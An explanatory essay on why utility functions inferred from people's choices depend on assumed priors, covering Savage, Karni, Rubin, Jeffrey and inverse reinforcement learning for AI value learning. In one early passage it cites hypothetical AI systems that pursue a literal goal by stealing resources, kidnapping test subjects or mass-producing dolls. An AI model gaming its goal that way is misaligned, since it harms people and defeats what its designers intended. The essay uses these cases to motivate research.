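# Why a utility function extracted from people depends on a prior

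## What it means to extract a utility function from a person

Extracting a utility function from a person means using her choices, her statements or the workings of her brain to infer a set of numbers that sums up what she wants. Economists have long estimated such numbers to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, want to give the numbers to a machine as its goal. This use is more demanding because the machine would act for the person in situations she has never met and with information she lacks.

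A person's choices depend on what she expects to happen as well as on what she wants. Someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food, or she may think the kitchen has closed. To tell which, an observer has to find out what she believes, or assume it. Some decision theorists and alignment researchers go further and doubt that there is any fact about her wants apart from her beliefs. The question is how much of this is right, and what it implies for a machine that acts on her behalf.

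### Preference, belief and expected utility

A preference is a ranking of options, but theorists disagree about what in the person does the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, is that a preference is simply a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. A person's choices can conflict with their judgements. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a psychological test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand that they will then receive the two on the other tray. An observer who equated preference with choice would have to conclude that these children want fewer treats.

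In the sense most relevant here, a probability measures how confident someone is that something is true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is a person's probability distribution, meaning the probabilities they assign to all the possibilities, before they see the evidence in question. Conditioning is the standard way to update those probabilities on the evidence. The new probability of A after learning E is the old probability that A and E are both true, divided by the old probability of E.

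A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a person whose preference fits the theory ranks options by that average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when rain has a probability of 0.6. Two utility functions can put the outcomes in the same order and still lead her to opposite choices:

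| | Rain-averse walker | Rain-tolerant walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of staying dry with free hands | 10 | 8 |
| Utility of staying dry but carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of getting wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it at home | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

A change of belief can also change the choice. Suppose the rain-averse walker sees a clear sky and thinks that a quarter of rainy days and three quarters of dry days start that way. Before she looked, the probability of rain and a clear sky together was 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the probability of a clear sky was 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45. Her new probability of rain is therefore 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 6.7 to her and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it, although her utility function has not changed.

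An observer who sees only that a walker has no umbrella therefore can't tell why she left it. She may tolerate rain and give it a probability of 0.6, or she may dislike rain and give it a probability of 0.4, in which case leaving the umbrella is worth 6 to her. Each explanation is a prior-utility pair, which is a prior and a utility function that together reproduce her preferences.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

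People who model a person or a machine as maximising a utility function often appeal to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield each of several prizes with a stated probability. The theorem requires four things of a person's preference among lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two options she ranks one above the other or holds them equal.
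- Transitivity: if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: for any option that falls between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her.
- Independence: if two lotteries share a component, that component makes no difference to how she ranks them.

Whoever meets these conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, for some utility function.

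The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to find the numbers. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Theorists call the utility function unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, but can't change them in any other way.

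The procedure relies on the probability of 3/4 stated in the lottery. Wakker and Zank (1999) note that von Neumann and Morgenstern deal with decisions in which the probabilities are already given. Suppose the traveller distrusts the draw and puts the chance of Cardiff at 1/2. Her indifference then means that Bangkok has a utility of 0.5 for her, but the observer, using the official odds, records 0.75. The theorem gives a utility function relative to a set of probabilities, so an observer who uses the wrong probabilities gets the wrong utilities, even from an accurate record of her preferences.

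Outside a casino, options seldom come with stated odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to that day. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that, under further assumptions, a rich enough set of preferences determines both a probability function and a utility function. Much of the later dispute concerns those assumptions. Real people violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, as Sotala points out, but separating belief from value is just as much a problem for someone who never does.

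### Why let a machine learn values

Many alignment researchers gave up on having programmers write the goal down themselves, and Soares (2015) explains why in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A very capable system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, since nothing in the goal rules this out. Soares also discusses an early proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then have a more powerful system produce as many of them as possible. The most efficient way to do so would be to manufacture many small animatronic dolls. Each patch to the goal (only real humans, no drugs) blocks one unwanted solution, but the system then searches for another.

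Soares compares the problem with recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a rule by hand for what counts as a cat, but people can train a system on labelled examples. Value learning takes the same indirect approach to goals, with the AI inferring what people want and then acting to bring it about. According to the wiki entry *value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed the idea in 2011. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes its most ambitious form, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and optimises it more capably than humans could. This ambition makes it pressing to separate beliefs from values. A system that merely imitates a person can copy her mistaken beliefs about the weather, but one meant to do better than she does must correct those beliefs while still pursuing what she wants.

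The best-known technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a record of somebody's behaviour, such as an expert's routes through a city (an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), and looks for the reward function that best explains it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

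### Whose prior, and about what

Discussions of value learning use the word "prior" for three different things. Suppose a household assistant has to decide whether to pack the walker's umbrella. Her belief about the chance of rain before she looked outside is part of *the person's prior about the world*. The assistant has its own weather data, and the probabilities it starts from make up *the AI's prior about the world*. The assistant is also unsure what sort of person she is, and the weights it initially gives to the possible answers are *the AI's prior over hypotheses about the person*.

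Work on value learning usually involves hypotheses about the person. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes an AI that begins with an uncertain model of human values and refines it by observing behaviour, and *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions. But a distribution over utility functions is not enough to interpret a person's behaviour, because a hypothesis that predicts behaviour must also include what the person believes.

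In the umbrella example, suppose the assistant gives equal weight to three hypotheses: the walker is rain-averse and puts rain at 0.6, she is rain-averse and puts it at 0.4, or she is rain-tolerant and puts it at 0.6. She leaves the umbrella at home. That rules out the first hypothesis and leaves the other two with a probability of one half each. The next day the assistant packs for her, and its own forecast puts rain at 0.6. If she is rain-averse, it should pack the umbrella (expected utility 5 with it, 4 without). If she is rain-tolerant, it should not (4 with it, 4.4 without). Both hypotheses fit everything the assistant has seen, but they imply different ways to help her. If the assistant instead acted on her beliefs and values together, which is roughly what the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls policy alignment, it would leave the umbrella behind under either hypothesis. However,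 it would also ignore its own forecast, which may be better than hers.

### When a preference is not fully specified

Sometimes the only problem is a lack of data. We could offer the walker a prize and let her choose whether to receive it if it rains or if it stays dry. She will bet on rain if she thinks its probability is 0.6, and on dry weather if she thinks it is 0.4, so one more observation separates the two hypotheses. In practice the lack of data can be severe. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that many sets of values are consistent with any given behaviour, and that an AI must also predict how people would value outcomes it has little information about.

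The bet works, though, only if the prize is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. If the prize is a taxi ride, she may choose to receive it in the rain because taxis are more useful on wet days, and her choice would not show how likely she thinks rain is. An observer could then know her entire ranking, including choices she will never face, and still find several pairs of prior and utility function that fit it equally well. This is the normal case in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's prominent theory, where certain joint changes to the prior and utility function, now known as Jeffrey-Bolker rotations, leave every preference between events unchanged. More choices of the same kind cannot distinguish between such pairs, so an observer would need an assumption or some other kind of evidence, such as what she says about the weather.

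A person may also have no settled ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A person may leave such a pair unranked without considering the two equally good. Her ranking may also depend on chance. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant observes that someone who hears moral argument A and not B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears B and not A. If a machine reports a precise utility function for such a person, part of that function came from the machine.

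### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that a utility function depends on a prior has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that an observer cannot recover what a person wants from their choices, however many she records, without assuming something about what the person believes.

Rawat and Rust conclude that an observer who sees a sequence of choices cannot work back to a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future without further restrictions. By their count, a problem with ten situations and two available actions has 211 unknown quantities, and behaviour supplies only ten known ones. Researchers get an answer by assuming either the beliefs or the rewards. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and then solve for rewards. Researchers studying professional tennis players instead assumed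 the rewards, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred the servers' beliefs about where to aim from their choices. If neither is fixed, the estimate of what people value can partly reflect what they believe. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that this can happen to a learned reward when the model omits something relevant. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is shut may appear to dislike bridges.

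Knowing her beliefs does not finish the job either. Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let *h* be any function at all that gives each situation a number. Then the altered reward

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

explains her behaviour exactly as well as *r* does. Here *s*′ is the situation that comes next, β is the rate at which she discounts the future, and E is the average by her own probabilities. The formula pays a bonus for wherever she expects to arrive and takes it back when she leaves, so the bonuses cancel over the whole course of events. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains regardless of how rich the data are. It does no harm while the probabilities stay the same. Under different probabilities, as Rawat and Rust explain, the bonuses no longer cancel, and *r*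 and *r*′ can call for different behaviour. A machine that pairs an extracted reward with its own, better predictions is in just that position. The damage has limits, since some predictions about new circumstances come out the same for every reward that fits. Observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can also pin her rewards down to an additive constant, provided she knows how each environment works.

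She could still have a definite utility function in her head that her choices don't reveal. According to the strong thesis, she doesn't, because there is no separate utility function to identify. On this view the preference is what is real, and its division into a prior and a utility function is partly a convention, like the zero point of the utility scale. The user steven0461 created the entry on preference in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum. An early wording of that entry came close to this view: for an agent that maximises expected utility, preference "should specify both prior and utility function".

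The strong thesis needs more support than the weak one provides, because failing to measure something does not prove that it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on the standard interpretation, the utility function represents a person's desires and the probability function represents her beliefs. Most people would say they have both. The same entry mentions an awkward case for anyone who defines belief by preference, a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. She has no preferences that could reveal her beliefs, but she may well think rain is more likely than snow. A defender of the strong thesis can answer that such a belief makes no difference to what she would want done, so a machine that acts for her doesn't need to find it.

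## Reading belief and value from choices, 1926 to 2008

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to measure a person's beliefs and the strength of her desires from one set of choices. Savage turned a related idea into a full theorem in 1954. Both methods assume that a prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens, and her choices cannot show whether that is so. If the methods needed no assumptions of this kind, an observer with enough of her choices could work out both what she believes and what she wants, and the weak thesis would be false.

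### How Ramsey and Savage got both numbers

An observer seems to need to know someone's values to measure her beliefs, and her beliefs to measure her values. Ramsey avoided this circularity by looking for an event that has even odds and that the person does not care about for its own sake. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn reconstructs the procedure in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980.

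Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose also that, for any two prizes, she doesn't care which one she gets on heads and which on tails, so Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails is as good to her as the reverse. Ramsey called such an event "ethically neutral" and gave it a probability of 1/2. We can now use the coin to measure her utilities on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If she is indifferent between Dublin and a toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, Dublin is at 0.5. If she is also indifferent between Bangkok and a toss between Cardiff and Dublin, Bangkok is at 0.75.

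The utilities then give us the probabilities of other events. Suppose she would as soon have Bangkok for certain as a ticket that takes her to Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it does not. The expected utility of the ticket is simply her probability of rain, so that probability must be 0.75. In general, if she ranks *c* above *d* and *d* above *e*, and is indifferent between *d* and a ticket for *c* if event *A* happens and *e* otherwise, then

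P(*A*) = (*u*(*d*) − *u*(*e*)) / (*u*(*c*) − *u*(*e*)).

The method needs an endless supply of prizes, finely graded in utility, and Fishburn calls Ramsey's mathematics "deliberately concise and sometimes cryptic".

Savage reversed the order and found the beliefs first. In his set-up, a state is a way the world might turn out, and an event, such as rain, is a set of states. A consequence is what the person ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Leaving the umbrella at home is the act that leaves her soaked in the rainy states and with free hands in the dry ones. The person ranks all the acts, including many that nobody will ever offer her.

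Savage relied on bets like the one we offered the walker. If someone would rather have £100 depend on rain than on a rail strike, he counts rain as more probable for her. Three of his seven axioms are fairly routine. She must have a complete and transitive ranking, she must prefer something to something else, and a dominance condition extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. The other four do most of the work:

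- The sure-thing principle: states in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to how she ranks the acts.
- Stable order: if she prefers one consequence to another outright, she also prefers it as the consequence of any particular event. The only exceptions are "null" events, on which she never minds what she gets.
- Irrelevance of stakes: if she would rather have £100 depend on rain than on a strike, she would say the same of any other prize worth having.
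- Fine division: we can cut the world into events so small that changing what she gets in any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

A person who meets these conditions has comparative beliefs that fit exactly one probability function. Savage then treated acts as lotteries with those probabilities and used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to find her utility function *u*, which is unique up to scale and zero point. She ranks each act *f* by the average of *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all states *s*, weighted by her probabilities. Fine division requires infinitely many states, though two consequences are enough.

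In this formula *u* depends only on the consequence, so the state determines which consequence she gets but not how much it is worth to her. Savage's uniqueness result compares only prior-utility pairs that meet this condition. If we also allow utilities that depend on the state, his probabilities are no longer unique.

### Reweighting the prior

The economist Edi Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, shows how to construct the other pairs. Start with a person whose preferences fit a prior π and a utility function *u*. Choose any function *g* that gives each state a positive number, within some upper limit, and let *G* be the average of *g* by her prior. Now define a new prior and a new utility function:

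π′(*s*) = π(*s*) *g*(*s*) / *G*  and  *u*′(*c*, *s*) = *u*(*c*) / *g*(*s*).

Dividing by *G* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To calculate the expected utility of an act, we multiply π′ by *u*′ in each state, and *g*(*s*) cancels, leaving the old product divided by *G*. Since *G* is the same positive number for every act, this scales every expected utility by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of the acts.

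Suppose a woman planning her Saturday gives rain and sun a probability of 50 per cent each, and let *g* be 1 for rain and 3 for sun, so that the average of *g* is 2. Her new probability of rain is 0.5 × 1 / 2, or 25 per cent, and that of sun is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 75 per cent. We divide her sunny-day utilities by 3 and leave the rainy-day ones unchanged.

| | Original: rain (50%) | Original: sun (50%) | Expected utility | Reweighted: rain (25%) | Reweighted: sun (75%) | Expected utility |
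|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Museum | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Staying in | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Every expected utility has halved, but the museum still ranks first and the picnic second, and any other plans we added would also keep their order. Yet the two columns of beliefs describe quite different people. One has no idea what the weather will be, while the other is fairly confident of sun but gets less utility from sunny days.

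Savage's theorem picks one such pair by treating an act with the same consequence in every state as equally valuable in every state. Karni calls this a convention, because no axiom implies it and no choice could refute it. He regards beliefs as "measurable cognitive phenomena", but he argues that even if a person's beliefs take the form of exact probabilities, we have no way to test whether they are the ones Savage's theorem assigns to her. This supports the weak thesis from the previous section but does not settle the strong one.

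As with the umbrella, the choice of probabilities and utilities matters once a machine uses its own forecast. Suppose it forecasts a 70 per cent chance of sun. With the original utilities, the picnic has an expected utility of 8.4 and the museum 6.6, so the machine chooses the picnic. With the reweighted utilities, the figures are 2.8 and 3.8, so it chooses the museum.

The machine would avoid this conflict if it updated her prior instead of replacing it. Suppose the morning is clear, and clear mornings are twice as likely before a sunny day as before a wet one. Conditioning on this changes the odds of wet to sunny from 50:50 to 1:2 in the original description, and from 25:75 to 1:6 in the reweighted one. The picnic now wins under both descriptions, by the same ratio of 1.2 to 1. Evidence multiplies the weight of a given state by the same factor in every pair, so the pairs keep agreeing unless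 somebody replaces her prior with another.

### The man whose wife may die

How much real people value money can depend on which event occurs, so the problem is not limited to mathematical constructions such as dividing utilities by 3. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an example in a letter to Savage. The economist Jacques Drèze later published their exchange, which begins with the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In the example, a man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. To learn what he thinks of her chances, we ask him to bet on the outcome. But his life would be very different without her, and he might value the winnings differently too.

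In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), the philosopher Jean Baccelli makes the man a surgeon, "Mr. Smith", whose wife wants his opinion before she decides on the operation. Baccelli then works out four ways Smith might react to her death. In all four, a sum of *x* dollars, between 0 and 100, is worth *x* to him if she lives.

| Mr. Smith if she dies | Worth of *x* dollars to him then | His probability that she dies | What Savage's method yields |
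|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events by probability |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | Her death ranks below an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | Probability 0 |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Probability 1/3 |

An attentive observer would notice that the cautious husband's choice of bet depends on the size of the prize, which violates the irrelevance of stakes. Suppose he thinks some event has a probability of one tenth and can happen only if his wife lives. With $100 at stake, he prefers to bet on that event (0.1 × 100 = 10) rather than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). With $9 at stake, he prefers to bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5) rather than on the event (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). The ascetic husband violates stable order, because he would rather not have money once he is a widower. Neither man is irrational. As Baccelli points out, Savage's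 conditions here are requirements of the measuring technique, which fails when people don't meet them.

The other two husbands satisfy every axiom. The devastated man will not give up a cent for a prize that he would receive only after his wife's death, so an observer using Savage's method would think he is certain that she will live. The downhearted man behaves exactly like someone who finds money equally useful whether his wife lives or dies and who gives her a two-in-three chance of survival. If his wife inferred his professional opinion from his bets, she would get it wrong, and his bets would not reveal the mistake. Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer from such choices only that people give a probability above zero to any event in which they care what they get. We cannot infer which of two such events they think more likely.

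Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences in too little detail. On Baccelli's account of the letter, Savage held that the man stands to receive either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and that these can have different utilities. This removes the violations, but Savage's theory also requires the man to rank acts that give the same consequence in every state. One of these acts now yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails, and nobody could carry out such an act or coherently imagine it. Fishburn notes that the theory already had a milder form of this problem, since a person can hardly carry an umbrella on a bright, sunny day in a state where it rains. This did not much trouble Savage, because he thought the comparisons made sense as thought experiments.

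Baccelli also objects that if we build the state into every consequence, no preference could count as a case of state-dependent utility. Insurance economists routinely use such cases, for instance when they assume that a healthy person and a sick one have different uses for money.

### Dollars and yen

In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that an observer who adopts the pair in which prizes have a constant value, because it is the simplest, can reach two answers for the same person. Their example uses two currencies and just two states.

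Suppose a trader expects the dollar to be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen next month. The sums she deals in are small, so we can treat the value of money to her as proportional to the amount. She is indifferent between receiving one dollar if the rate is 100 yen and receiving one dollar if it is 150 yen. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states concludes that she assigns each state a probability of 50 per cent.

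One dollar is 100 yen when the dollar is weak and 150 yen when it is strong, so she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the weak state and 150 yen in the strong one. A second observer, who keeps accounts in yen and assumes that a yen has constant value, must conclude that 100 × P(weak) equals 150 × P(strong), which makes the weak state 60 per cent likely and the strong state 40 per cent.

Both observers have followed the rule, and the trader's bets satisfy the axioms in either currency. The reweighting here requires no contrived utilities, since it amounts to a change of currency with *g* in the ratio 3 to 2. If we learned that the trader lives in Osaka and pays her rent in yen, we would have a good reason to prefer the second account, but we would not have learned this from her bets.

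### Rubin's theorem

The statistician Herman Rubin asked what remains if we assume nothing about how values compare across states. He answered in a 1987 paper on a weak system of axioms for "rational" behaviour and "the nonseparability of utility from prior". According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin had hoped to find a consistent alternative to Bayesian decision-making, in which people maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. He made his axioms as weak as he could, but they still led to something very close to Bayesian behaviour.

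Rubin did not start from a ranking of options. He started from a rule that says, for any set of available actions, which of them, or which random mixtures of them, the person would accept. His axioms for a known state of the world run roughly as follows:

- She can choose from any set of one, two or three actions.
- If we remove options but leave the ones she would have chosen, her choice does not change.
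- If we draw one of several decision problems at random, she chooses in each as she would have if she had faced it alone. Rubin called this the "nature isn't against you" axiom.
- Two further conditions deal with infinite sets of actions and with continuity.

Together these give her a utility function for each state, unique up to scale and zero point. Rubin then added an equivalent of Savage's sure-thing principle to cover the case where she does not know the state. It follows that she judges an action *a* by a weighted sum (or, with infinitely many states, an integral) of the form

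*U*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) *u*ₛ(*a*),

where *u*ₛ is her utility function for state *s*.

The weights *w*(*s*) need not be a prior, even though they look like one, because each *u*ₛ has its own arbitrary scale. If we double the scale in one state and halve the weight there, her choices stay the same. Even if she has real probabilities, each weight is a probability multiplied by an unknown conversion rate. Rubin compared this to a group decision in which every state is a different person. We can know exactly what each member of the group wants and still have no common unit for comparing their satisfaction.

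For the woman planning her Saturday, the theorem gives how much each kind of weather contributes to each plan. The picnic gets 0 from rain and 6 from sun, and the museum gets 4 and 3. (We can rescale all of these together, or add a constant to every plan's figure for one kind of weather, without changing her choice.) The theorem does not determine whether the 6 is a probability of one half times a value of 12, or three quarters times 8. She can choose without knowing, because the museum's total is 7 and the picnic's is 6. If the morning is clear, she can double the sunny figures and choose again.

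According to Wechsler, Rubin concluded that a person can be perfectly coherent and Bayesian without any separation between utility and prior. He did not claim that the separation is wrong, and anyone is free to use a separate prior and utility function or to add axioms that imply them. The theorem is the best support this literature offers for the strong thesis, but it does not prove that thesis. It shows that rational choice does not require a separate prior and utility function in the person's head, though most people could still have both.

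Some have questioned whether Rubin's axioms are as weak as they look, because they assume a person can always randomise between actions with a roulette wheel, which seems to presuppose probabilities for the wheel. Wechsler mentions Fishburn's answer, which is to count the random mixtures as actions themselves. Rubin believed that someone who follows the axioms has a true utility function but may not know it, and that working it out exactly might take an infinitely fast and free computer. Later work extends the axioms to people who leave some options unranked.

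Wakker and Zank, among others, obtained similar undivided values in a setting closer to Savage's, and Baccelli agrees that such values are enough to predict much of economic behaviour. He still finds them unsatisfactory because sometimes we want to know the belief itself. Mrs. Smith, for example, wants to know her husband's medical opinion, and she can't work it out from the product of that opinion and his feelings about being widowed.

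### What it takes to separate them

Economists have proposed several ways to recover the beliefs. Each relies on an assumption or on extra evidence. Mr. Smith in his downhearted form is a good test of them because we know the right answer is 1/2.

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Aumann made the prizes lotteries with known odds. To measure someone's belief in an event, we find the roulette wheel she likes exactly as much as a bet on that event. Their theory works with a handful of states, where Savage's needs infinitely many, and experimenters can offer such bets in practice. Mr. Smith thinks the operation has a 1/2 chance of success, and money is worth half as much to him if his wife dies. For him, a bet that pays $100 if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. A wheel that pays $100 with probability *p*, whatever happens to his wife, is worth *p* × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 75*p*. He is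 indifferent when *p* is 2/3, so the method reports his belief as 2/3 instead of 1/2. Known odds give a scale for measuring belief, but separating belief from value still depends on assuming that the prizes are worth the same in every state, as Karni points out.

Incentive-compatible methods set payments so that people do best by reporting their true probabilities. One common scheme asks Mr. Smith for his probability *q* that the operation will succeed, then pays him 1 − (1 − *q*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *q*² dollars if it does not. Honesty maximises the expected payment, so it is the best policy for someone who values a dollar equally in either case. Mr. Smith values a dollar half as much if the patient dies, so if his true probability is 1/2, he maximises his expected utility by answering 2/3.

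Such schemes also go wrong for people who dislike risk. Baccelli credits Karni with a solution, published in 2009. In outline, the person states a probability, and a random draw then decides whether he gets a bet on the event or a lottery with known odds at least as good as the probability he stated. This removes the problem with risk, but it is still the roulette comparison with better incentives, so Mr. Smith would give the same answer, 2/3. Anyone can run these schemes on real people, and they work well when the event doesn't change what the money is worth, but an observer has to know in advance that it doesn't.

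Karni and the economist David Schmeidler instead asked people about hypothetical situations. Mr. Smith's bets show that a dollar counts for 0.5 with him if his wife lives and 0.25 if she dies. We now ask him to rank lotteries over complete outcomes, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". We stipulate the probability of success as well as the payment, so his answers reveal only his values, not his own opinion of her chances. If they show that money would be worth half as much to him as a widower, we divide 0.5 and 0.25 by the relative values of money, 1 and 0.5, and find that he considers both outcomes equally likely.

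The separation works only if his hypothetical preferences agree with his actual ones wherever the two overlap. Even then, the method cannot quantify the devastated husband's beliefs. We can at least use it to learn that he ignores bets on his wife's death because he would not care about the money, not because he thinks she can't die.

Mr. Smith can answer such questions, but nobody can offer him the choices they describe. Baccelli explains that to choose between a lottery in which the operation succeeds nine times in ten and one in which it succeeds twice in ten, Mr. Smith would have to choose what to believe about the operation. Real decision-makers never do this, because they act on the beliefs they already have. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to rely on preferences that choices cannot reveal, which means giving up the doctrine that choices are the only evidence.

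In 2008 Karni tried to avoid that conclusion with a theory that uses events the person can influence. Economists normally regard such influence as a nuisance. Drèze, who began this line of work in 1961, gave the example of an archer who gets $100 if he misses the target. His willingness to take the bet is little evidence of how confident he is in his aim, because he can miss on purpose. The paper *States and Eventualities* argues that Savage's states must be independent of the process by which we observe preferences. Drèze and Karni built theories that use the influence as a source of information.

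In one of Karni's examples, a man may learn his cholesterol level before he chooses a diet and an insurance policy. A diet matters to him because it is a burden and because it changes his chances of a heart attack. If a policy's payments leave him exactly as well off after a heart attack as without one, he has no reason to care about the odds, so the blood test result should not change how he ranks the diets. If we find a policy with that effect, we learn from his choices which payments are worth the same to him with and without a heart attack, which Savage had to assume.

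The reweighting can predict the wrong choice when a person's actions change the probabilities. Suppose a woman puts her chance of illness at 50 per cent if she does not exercise and 25 per cent if she does, with a utility of 4 for being ill and 10 for being healthy. Ignoring the effort, exercise is worth 8.5 to her and idleness 7. If we apply *g* again, with 1 for illness and 3 for health, its average is 2.5 with exercise and 2 without, so the two expected utilities no longer shrink in the same proportion. Exercise drops to 3.4 and idleness to 3.5, and the reweighted pair wrongly predicts that she will not exercise. An observer could correct the prediction by supposing that she enjoys exercise for its own sake. But no fixed amount of enjoyment would also give the right predictions when we vary how much money she stands to receive in sickness and in health.

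Karni's result needs its own assumptions. New information must change people's beliefs but not their tastes, and their feelings about money in a given state of health must not depend on which diet they are following. There must also be payments that make up for the bad outcome. Karni admits that these may not exist, and no sum would compensate the devastated husband, for example.

People do make choices of this kind, such as picking diets and insurance policies. But a complete record would have to include their plans for every possible test result and every conceivable policy, and no observer will ever have more than a fraction of that. Baccelli raises the more basic objection that the method doesn't apply to people who can't influence the event in question. Mr. Smith has no influence over his wife's operation, and an expert on the economy has none over the next recession, but we may badly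 want to know what they think.

Karni also shows why having the correct prior and utility function can matter even to somebody who only wants to predict behaviour. An insurer may describe a client's present preferences perfectly with the wrong pair. When new information arrives and the insurer redesigns the policy, the client may accept the new terms but no longer have a reason to take care of himself. A machine that changes what a person can do, as well as what she knows, would run the same risk.

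We could also ask Mr. Smith what he thinks his wife's chances are, which Baccelli calls the direct approach. Economists tend to distrust it because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and economists want the beliefs a person is prepared to act on. But a devastated husband won't act on anything that depends on her death, so what he says may be the only evidence of what he believes.

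## One preference, many pairs of prior and utility, 1965 to 2009

Savage asked people to rank acts that nobody could carry out, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey published a theory without such acts, in which a person ranks only events that she thinks might happen, including things she might do. But then even her complete ranking fits many different priors. Vladimir Nesov posted a short proof of this result on LessWrong in 2009, which brought it into discussions of how to formalise human preference.

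### Ranking events

Suppose a hospital in another city offers a nurse a job. Things could go three ways, which we can call worlds, and she has a probability *p* and a utility *u* for each.

| World | Probability *p* | Utility *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She goes and is unhappy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. She stays | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3. She goes and loves it | 0.2 | 2.25 |

An event is a set of worlds, so "she takes the job" is the event that contains worlds 1 and 3. Jeffrey values an event at its conditional expected utility. This is the average utility of its worlds, weighted by how likely each would be if the event happened:

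*U*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*), with both sums taken over the worlds *x* in *A*.

Taking the job is worth (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.25) / (0.5 + 0.2), which comes to 1. Staying is also worth 1, so she is indifferent between them.

We can think of this ranking as a ranking of news. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) gives the example of Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal. She would be more pleased to learn that Alice is handling it than that Bob is. She doesn't care about either editor, but she thinks Alice is more likely to accept the paper.

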